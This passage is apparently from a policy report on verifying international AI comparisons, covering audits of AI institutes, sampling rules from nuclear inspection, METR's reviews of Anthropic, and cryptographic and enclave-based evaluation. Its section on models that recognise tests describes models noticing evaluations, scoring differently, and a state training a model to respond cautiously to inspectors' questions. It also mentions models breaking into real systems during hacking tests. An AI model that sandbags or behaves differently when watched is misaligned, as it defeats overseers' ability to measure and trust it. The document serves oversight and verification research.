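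DeepSeek had an interest in the comparison as well. According to CAISI, the benchmarks in the company's own report made V4 Pro look about level with American models that were two months old. But CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as acknowledging that the model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The developer and the American government therefore both put V4 Pro behind the frontier, with estimates a few months apart.

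Critics have focused more on the trend. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder also wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI's next result did not fit a pattern of steady American gains. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar to an American model from the previous December, a gap of about six months. The research group Epoch AI later put the gap between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. These estimates concern different models at different times, but they suggest that CAISI's earlier figure was at the high end of a plausible range.

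### What others could repeat

The results for the Chinese models in these comparisons are unusually easy to check because the models' weights are open. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, and anyone with enough computing power could do the same. CAISI also reproduced some of each developer's published scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 to check that it had set the models up properly.

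Open weights also let outsiders check how much the test setup affects scores. On mathematics questions, CAISI used a prompt format that GLM-5.2's developer recommended, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it. If CAISI had used a plain prompt, the developer or anyone else could have rerun the test and exposed the difference.

Several parts are much harder to repeat. CAISI owns the software-rewriting benchmark and some of the security tests, and keeps them private. That protects them from contamination, but readers must trust CAISI on both the questions and the grading. The hacking benchmark that showed a wide gap is public, so outsiders can check that part, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

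The American half of the comparison is also harder to check. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the abilities of the leading American models using versions that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public. When it tested safeguards, it switched the American companies' extra filters back on but ran the Chinese models without any added filters, as a user hosting them would. CAISI disclosed this and warned that results through the Chinese companies' own services might differ. The comparison is fair for someone deciding whether to host GLM-5.2, but it does not show whether Z.ai protects its customers worse than OpenAI does.

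A second government joined the next evaluation. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that, on average, Moonshot's newer model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes published the results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so outsiders could not immediately repeat the test. British involvement makes a crude falsification less likely, but Britain is a close American ally, and a country with no interest in the outcome would be a more convincing check.

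*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun to build a state-led safety benchmark. If they use it to rank American models, they should face the same questions as CAISI. Most leading American models are closed, so the results would be harder for others to reproduce than CAISI's results on Chinese models.

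### Control over the American testers

The White House has tightened its control over CAISI. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July.

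By November the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Nobody in these accounts alleges that an official changed a score, but a government that decides whether a result is published can shape the public comparison without changing any figures.

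The White House plan asked CAISI to test whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In the 2025 test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The later GLM-5.2 assessment has no such section, and readers cannot tell from the omission whether CAISI dropped the test or ran it and withheld the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether CAISI would test future models for this.

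### Protecting the compiler

A body that compiles AI comparisons would be easier to defend against political pressure if no single member could do much damage by leaving. If one government pays 40% of the budget, its withdrawal would put many staff jobs at risk. Capping each member's share at 10% and collecting contributions several years in advance would make a threat to withdraw much weaker. The body should also not sell advice to the governments it ranks. However, it needs models to test, and funding rules can't guarantee access to them. Without American cooperation, it would lose early access to many of the best ones.

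How the head is appointed and removed matters as much as the budget. A fixed term, with removal only for published reasons, would make it harder for a government to replace someone who published an unwelcome result. Transformer describes a proposed American law that would write CAISI's role into statute and raise its funding from about $15 million this year to $20 million, the most that a House committee's spending ceiling allows. The law would make the centre more stable, but the centre would still belong to one of the governments being compared. An international body could have members from several regions choose its head jointly, so that no single country could appoint or dismiss the head.

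Deciding who should see drafts is harder. Kim's office saw China's rank before publication, and the attempts to change it followed within days. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank consider keeping rankings within the team until the report was final. But a country needs a chance to correct real mistakes about itself. The compiler could show each country its own data without any ranks or scores, and publish every change the country requests. It could hear complaints about the method at any time, but apply a new method only from the next edition. The Doing Business team already held changes of method until the next edition, but it had never written the rule down, and in 2019 Djankov overrode it.

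The easiest safeguard to adopt is probably a log of every change made after the draft, recording who made it and why. The compiler should keep a copy where its own managers cannot edit it, and publish the results with and without the late changes. Readers of Doing Business 2018 would then have seen China ranked 85th without the late changes and 78th with them, along with the three altered answers and the names of the people who altered them. Some late changes are honest corrections, so a log would not prove misconduct. But the Bank would have had to explain publicly why it reconsidered only China's answers, and only after seeing China's rank.

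## Independent audits and inspections

A log of late changes helps only if the people who change a figure also record the change. Independent auditors can find changes that nobody logged, because they examine the data and its origins themselves. The audited party does not control these auditors or choose them on its own. How much they find depends mostly on what they are allowed to see and how they choose what to check.

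### An audit step by step

Suppose a country's AI institute reports that a model solved 130 of 200 hacking tasks (65%). The model solved only 120 (60%), and someone at the institute changed ten failures to successes.

The auditor and the compiling body first agree on which model and version, tasks, settings and dates the audit will cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. Developers run many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, and an audit of the best-behaved version reveals little about the rest. Even the same version can behave differently after its developer relaxes a filter or gives it a new tool.

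The institute should not choose its auditor alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms, so that companies cannot seek out a lenient auditor. The compiling body could propose several qualified teams to a state and let it reject one or two. The state could then avoid a team it had a real objection to, without being able to choose a friendly one.

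The auditor next needs access to the model, the test environment and the records. Some of this material is sensitive, and Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from company mergers, where a "clean team" sees confidential documents but takes no part in decisions that the documents could improperly influence. The institute should also be unable to watch the auditor's tests, because it could then prepare its model for the same questions next time. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor run confidential questions on a confidential model.

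The institute gives the auditor a complete list of its 200 transcripts before the auditor draws a random sample from it. An institute that knew the sample in advance could alter those transcripts and leave the rest unchanged.

An auditor can check the published 65% by tracing each sampled success back to the transcript and the computer's own log, which reveals successes that never happened. This check alone would miss an institute that ran the test ten times and reported the best result. To find runs that the institute left out, the auditor also has to trace each run in the logs forward to the published figure.

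The auditor can also repeat the test, but scores vary by chance. If the model has a 60% chance of solving each task, about one honest run in twelve will score 65% or more, so a rerun that scores 60% is weak evidence that the institute falsified a reported 65%. The transcripts are much better evidence, because chance cannot explain why a task logged as a failure appears as a success in the institute's table. Repeating the test is more useful for detecting a large discrepancy, such as the gap between a special version of a model and the released one.

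Audit findings need to distinguish mistakes from manipulation. In the International Network's third joint test, model judges and human graders disagreed on roughly a quarter of the answers about fraud and leaks. An auditor who treated every disagreement as cheating would often flag honest data as suspicious. The direction of the errors helps tell the two apart. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt the model, three errors will all help it about one time in eight, but ten will all help it only about one time in a thousand. An auditor who finds three favourable errors in a sample should therefore check the remaining transcripts before accusing anyone.

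The institute can then reply. If it shows, for example, that the auditor used an outdated version of a task, the auditor should correct the error. But the institute should not be able to negotiate the conclusion, so the auditor could publish the institute's objections next to the findings rather than work them into the text.

The published report should list what the auditor asked for and did not receive. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. In financial auditing, this usually means that the auditor qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. That is a sensible model for states too, because a refusal leaves a state's figure unconfirmed but does not prove it false.

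### What different kinds of access reveal

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity as it runs, and modify the model, for instance by training it further. Neither includes the developer's training data, test logs or records of how it used its compute, and several common manipulations leave traces only in those materials.

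| Manipulation | Queries only | Model internals | Training and testing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test questions | Sometimes, if the model recites them or does worse on new questions | Sometimes, if signs of memorisation remain | Usually, if the training data are complete |
| Submitting a special version | Often, by comparing its answers with the released version's | Yes, if the auditor can compare the weights of both | Yes, if release records are honest |
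| Training the model to fail | Sometimes, with better prompts and more attempts | More often, because brief retraining may restore the ability | Often, if the records include that training |
| Reporting the best of many runs | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the logs include every run |
| Changing grades | Only when a rerun differs by more than luck allows | The same | Yes, by comparing grades with transcripts |
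| Narrowing the definition of an incident | No | No | Yes, if officials kept the wider list |

Nearly every entry in the right-hand column depends on records that the supplier keeps, even though that column looks the strongest. A supplier willing to change ten grades may also be willing to change ten log entries. White-box access depends less on the supplier's honesty about the past because the auditor examines the model directly, but the supplier could still hand over the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to check that the audited model is the one in use.

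Compute records can reveal undeclared work that auditors cannot detect by examining the model. If a developer's chips performed 100 units of work in a year and its declared training, testing and customer service account for 70, the auditor can ask about the other 30. The gap might result from poor bookkeeping or from a model that the developer never declared. Brundage and colleagues note that such accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors working at lower levels of assurance will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

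### How many records to check

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem of choosing what to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, cannot measure every container in a large store. It uses an approximate rule for the size of a random sample:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

- *N* is the number of items or records on the declared list.
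- *D* is the number of false ones that the inspector wants to be able to catch.
- β is the chance the inspector will accept of missing all *D* of them.
- *n* is the number to check.

A random sample of *n* of the *N* records has a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N* of missing any particular false record, and about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D* of missing all *D* false records. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for *n* gives the rule. The detection probability, the chance that the check reveals a real manipulation, is 1 − β.

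The institute in the example has 200 records, 10 of them false. With β at 0.05, the auditor must check 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or about 52 records. On average, the sample will contain two or three of the false records. If only one record is false, the auditor must check 190.

| Records on the list | False records | Records to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 52 |
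| 200 | 4 | 106 |
| 200 | 1 | 190 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 5,178 |

The sample size an auditor needs depends far more on the share of false records than on the length of the list. When 5% are false, a sample of 60 is enough for 20,000 records, hardly more than for 200. Single changes are hard to find, but in a test score they also do little harm. Changing one grade in 200 moves the score by half a percentage point. An institute that wants five points must change ten grades, which a modest sample is likely to catch. A single change can do much more harm if the record carries a lot of weight, such as the incident total for a whole region. An auditor should check all records of that kind and sample the rest.

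Inspectors set *D* to the number of items a cheat would need to falsify. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. If each container holds 2 kilograms, a state would have to empty four, so *D* is 4. A body that compiles AI scores could similarly set *D* to the number of grades a supplier would have to change to gain a place in the ranking.

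The rule assumes that auditors recognise every false record they examine. If they recognise only 70% of them, the sample in the example must grow from 52 to about 74. If just one record is false, even checking all 200 gives only a 70% chance of finding it.

The more serious weakness is that an auditor can sample only what is on the list, so even a large sample cannot include an undeclared record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how records can be left out by accident. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three cases in which they had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, its staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search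 to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A random sample of the original 141,000 could not have included the fourth case. Auditors therefore need other sources to look for undeclared records and sites.

### Vaccination records and payments for results

The best measured example of audits checking figures that governments had a reason to inflate comes from vaccination. In 2000, Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

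Gavi's data quality audits sent outside auditors to a sample of districts and clinics, where they recounted the doses in the clinics' registers and compared the totals with what the country had reported. A country passed if the registers supported at least 80% of the doses it had reported. For example, a country that reported 10,000 doses would score 82% and pass if the registers supported 8,200.

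That margin was much more generous than it looked, because Gavi paid for growth. Suppose a country honestly reported 7,500 children one year, then reported 10,000 the next year when its registers supported only 8,200. It would claim 2,500 additional children instead of 700 and still pass the audit. An audit's tolerance should therefore be set relative to the quantity that earns the reward. In an AI ranking, that quantity is often the gap between countries ranked next to each other, and a tolerance of 20% would allow almost any reordering.

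The audit also traced figures back only as far as the clinic's register. If a nurse recorded a vaccination for a child who never came, the register, the district report and the national total would still match. A household survey avoids this problem by asking families and looking at children's vaccination cards. *Tracking Progress Towards Universal Childhood Immunisation and the Impact of Global Initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, Lancet, 2008) compared the two kinds of evidence. According to official figures, countries in the scheme had vaccinated 13.9 million additional children. The surveys suggested 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). At $20 a child, the survey estimate justified about $150 million in payments, but Gavi had paid about $290 million.

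Surveys also contain errors, because parents forget doses and lose cards, but the official total is far outside Lim and colleagues' range. The comparison does not show who inflated the figures, or how much of the gap came from lying rather than bad bookkeeping, because a clinic that counts the same child twice creates the same gap as one that invents a child.

An auditor of AI data can make the same mistake of checking only the paperwork. A register of AI accidents may match the national total even if hospitals never entered their worst cases. To find those cases, the auditor would have to visit some of the hospitals and speak to staff or patients. AI test scores are easier to check because the auditor can often rerun the test.

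### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is more useful if readers know how much deception the auditor could have caught. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment |
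| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
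| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

AAL-4 is for parties that do not trust each other. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and suggest it may one day be needed to check cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. Auditors would assume a well-funded opponent was trying hard to cheat. Several independently selected audit teams would inspect data centres at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn bounties for reporting undeclared compute.

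Auditors assume much more goodwill at the lower levels. At AAL-1, they take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they assume that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the parts they did not examine resemble the parts they did. An AAL-2 audit could catch a developer that reported its best run and left the others in its logs, but probably not one that made its practice runs on a separate, undeclared system. A shared system in which states have strong reasons to cheat would therefore need at least AAL-3, and one between rivals would need AAL-4.

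Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was available when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. That is little compared with the cost of building an advanced model, but a poor country with one modest AI institute could not easily pay it.

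These levels also concern companies, and a government can obstruct an audit in ways that a company cannot, such as by forbidding staff to speak to auditors, classifying the compute records or denying a visa. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-4 will probably need governments' involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. When a government is itself suspected of cheating, its involvement helps only if other governments have equal standing in the audit.

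### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. These are the most developed outside reviews in AI. They show what outsiders learn under different terms, though Anthropic's conduct is not evidence about any state.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. The reviewers used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR said it changed some wording and clarified its method in response to comments but kept its conclusions.

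Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

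The reviewers could therefore check whether Anthropic's argument supported its conclusion and whether the public version left a flattering impression, but with no logs to sample and no model to test, they could not verify the facts in the report. Their review falls short even of AAL-1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, since that level includes direct queries to the models. A compiling body that received only a state's written account of its tests would be in the same position.

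Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much wider access. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but it thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

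However, readers could not follow all of the reasoning. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers could not tell whether an argument lacked evidence or the evidence had been redacted.

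Auditors should judge a claim separately from the evidence offered for it. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, though the conclusion could still have been correct. For a shared system, a verdict of "probably true, but the supplier has not shown it" would be more informative than a simple pass or fail.

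METR has also assessed several companies together, which is closer to what a compiling body needs. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, all within the same four weeks. One team that examines competitors over the same period can apply the same standards to each. Separate reviewers would leave readers wondering whether a difference came from the company or the reviewer.

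Some claims may be too vague for any auditor to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A claim that a model solved 130 of 200 named tasks is far easier to audit than a claim that its risk is low, so shared systems would do well to start with claims of the first kind.

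### Auditors who depend on those they audit

Anthropic voluntarily expanded METR's access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and internal tools, and could publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still remove some information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's permission to publish.

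OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

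The interview rule shows how an agreement's wording can affect an audit. A company has a fair reason for such a rule, since employees may be mistaken or say something they shouldn't. But employees are often the only people who know about a run missing from the logs. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know it from the inside. METR's first assessment will also be narrow, covering a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader.

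An auditor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money from the company. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company, which removes one conflict of interest but not this one. An audit is not fully independent in the strict sense if the audited company chooses the auditor and can end the contract. A compiling body could reduce this dependence by paying auditors from a common fund, rotating them, and fixing their access for several years. It would still need the state, and often a company, to keep allowing that access.

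### When the inspected party withdraws consent

Even a treaty-based inspection system can quickly lose its ability to monitor a state, as the IAEA's did in Iran. In 2021 Iran stopped applying an agreement that had given inspectors wider access, and in 2022 it removed some of the agency's cameras. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, the president signed it on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left within days.

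Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, and in September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. By November, the agency had been unable to verify that stock for five months.

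Iran was still bound by its safeguards agreement after its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but the agency had no means to enforce the agreement. Iranian officials said the decision by the IAEA's board had helped prepare the way for the attacks, and that inspections could expose the sites to more. Even if that fear is justified, outsiders cannot tell where the uranium is. The suspension is a proven case of withholding, but it does not prove that Iran diverted the material.

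A gap of this kind does lasting damage because inspectors rely on an unbroken record. Cameras and seals show that nothing has moved since the last measurement. Once the record breaks, inspectors have to measure everything again and rely on the state's account of what happened in between. A few months could be long enough to train a new AI model, and the state could later supply logs that left it out. Storing copies of earlier logs outside the country would at least protect the record up to the day access ended.

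AI testers have even less protection, since most of their access is voluntary. When the White House asked two companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, the institute had no treaty to appeal to.

### Models that recognise tests

An auditor with every form of access may still measure behaviour that occurs only during audits. This problem has grown quickly. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that finding, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

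A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This result, from one test, is the reverse of the fear that a model will behave well only when it thinks somebody is watching. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

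The models' success rate depended heavily on what they thought the test measured. When they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the genuine warnings for planted ones. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study is good evidence that recognising a test can raise or lower a score, so an auditor cannot correct for it just by subtracting a few points.

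This affects some results much more than others. A model cannot solve a hard hacking task merely by recognising that it is being tested, so a high ability score remains informative. A low ability score is more doubtful because the model may have performed below its ability, and a good behaviour score is doubtful because the model may behave worse outside tests. A state could exploit this by having a developer train a model to recognise an inspector's questions and respond cautiously to them. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish such a model from one that had learned to recognise tests by accident.

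More realistic tests help only for a while, because OpenAI found that each new generation of models notices inconsistencies that earlier ones missed, even in simulations built from real conversations. Auditors must therefore keep rebuilding their tests. Auditors can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Those records belong to the developer and contain customers' private work, so a foreign auditor may find them harder to obtain than the model.

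## Proving a result without revealing the model

An auditor who keeps rebuilding tests also has to keep them secret, or developers could train for them. Yet sending the questions to a company's servers reveals them to the company. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the company has good reason to refuse, because anyone who copied the weights could sell them or run the model without its safeguards. Trask, Messing and colleagues wrote in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they knew of no outside evaluator who had received a leading company's weights unencrypted just to protect a benchmark.

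Companies can promise not to store an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator cannot check that they keep the promise. Rival states would trust such a promise even less. A British institute would be very reluctant to send secret questions about biological weapons to a server in China, and a Chinese institute would be just as reluctant to send its own to California. Cryptographic commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could help to solve this problem.

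### How the tools work

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without showing it. A developer can make one by running the model's file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of up to 78 digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer that publishes the fingerprint therefore cannot later pass off another file as the original. A fingerprint alone does not hide data that are easy to guess. A rival could work out a committed whole-number score between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities, so the developer hashes the score together with a long random number, which stays secret until the score is revealed.

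A commitment can also cover a long list. An institute with 200 test transcripts hashes each one, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top fingerprint remains. To prove that a particular transcript was on the list, it reveals that transcript and about eight fingerprints along the path to the top. If the institute publishes the top fingerprint before an auditor draws a random sample, it cannot rewrite the sampled transcripts afterwards.

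A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets outsiders recognise the chip's signature. When an enclave starts, it creates a new key and encrypts everything it holds in memory. It also computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the fingerprints. This signed record, called an attestation, lets an outsider check whether the enclave is running the software they agreed to. The check is of little use unless someone can rebuild that software from public source code and get the same fingerprints. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection also depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding.

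With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model on its own machines and proves mathematically that the model it committed to gave a certain answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or relying on a trusted chip. Most of a language model's computation consists of very long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets a checker verify a sum without adding it up.

Suppose *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*, and the developer claims that the values of *f* at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 11.

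1. The developer adds the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 but leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The checker puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, which matches the claim.
2. The checker picks a random *x*, say 7, for which 5*x* + 3 is 38. The developer must now show that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 38. It sends *f*(7, *y*) = 10*y* + 14, and the checker confirms that 14 + 24 = 38.
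3. The checker picks a random *y*, say 4, for which 10*y* + 14 is 54. It now needs only one value of *f* itself, and *f*(7, 4) is indeed 54.

A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false expression in the first step, such as 4*x* + 4. This equals the true expression, 5*x* + 3, only at *x* = 1. If the checker picks any other *x*, the developer has to lie again in the next step, and the last step exposes the lie unless the developer gets lucky with a later pick. Real systems pick from so many numbers that the chance of such luck is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The developer answers the final question by opening its commitment at one point, and random masking keeps the exchange from revealing the weights.

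Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the model secret from the evaluator, but they can't keep the questions secret from the developer, who has to see them to run the model on them. An evaluator could reveal the questions only after the developer has committed to a model, which would stop the developer from training that model on them. But the evaluator could not safely reuse the questions. An enclave can keep both the model and the questions secret.

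### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an institute in one country wants to test a company's model in another country on 200 secret hacking tasks. The procedure below combines the enclave method from *Double Blind Evals* with the public log of results proposed in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | What happens | Cheat it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model | Swapping in another model later |
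| 2 | The institute publishes a fingerprint of the tasks, grading code and settings | Changing the tasks or marking after seeing the answers |
| 3 | One side starts an enclave, and both send it a fresh random number and check its signed reply | Running different software, or reusing an old attestation |
| 4 | Each side encrypts its material for this enclave alone and uploads it | Reading the tasks, or copying the model |
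| 5 | Each side approves the other's code | Hiding an instruction that sends secrets out |
| 6 | The enclave enters the start of the run in a public log | Running the test ten times and reporting the best score |
| 7 | The enclave runs the test and signs the score together with both fingerprints | Editing the score, or attaching it to another model |
| 8 | Customers check that the model they use has the fingerprint in the log | Releasing a different model from the one tested |

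Approving code is awkward because each side's code may itself contain secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes basic operations, such as adding tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues log only finished results. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, and could use this to stop a run before its score becomes public. If the start of each run were logged too, a stopped run would leave an entry without a score, which would at least prompt questions.

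### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with three stages. In the first, an enclave can compress a large model and certify that the compressed version came from the original. In the second, an enclave runs the test and publishes the signed result. In the third, a customer's enclave checks that it is running the tested model and attaches the audit result to each answer.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and harmful conversation. The Amazon enclaves they used could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so they compressed the model and ran it on ordinary processors.

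| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about twice as much as the same processing power without one, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but in the results that figure is for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

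The compressed model also scored 7.5 points lower than the full one, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. An enclave can certify where a compressed model came from, but not that it performs like the original. A state that wanted a low hacking score could therefore welcome a rule that allowed compression.

Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from running a model in an enclave. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for well-configured models on NVIDIA's B200 chips. With standard software the slowdown could reach 30–40%, and training inside enclaves ran 10–13% slower. One of their tests used a model with 229 billion weights on eight chips in one machine. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not measure security. Still, a developer whose model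 fits on one such machine can hardly refuse an enclave test because of running costs.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

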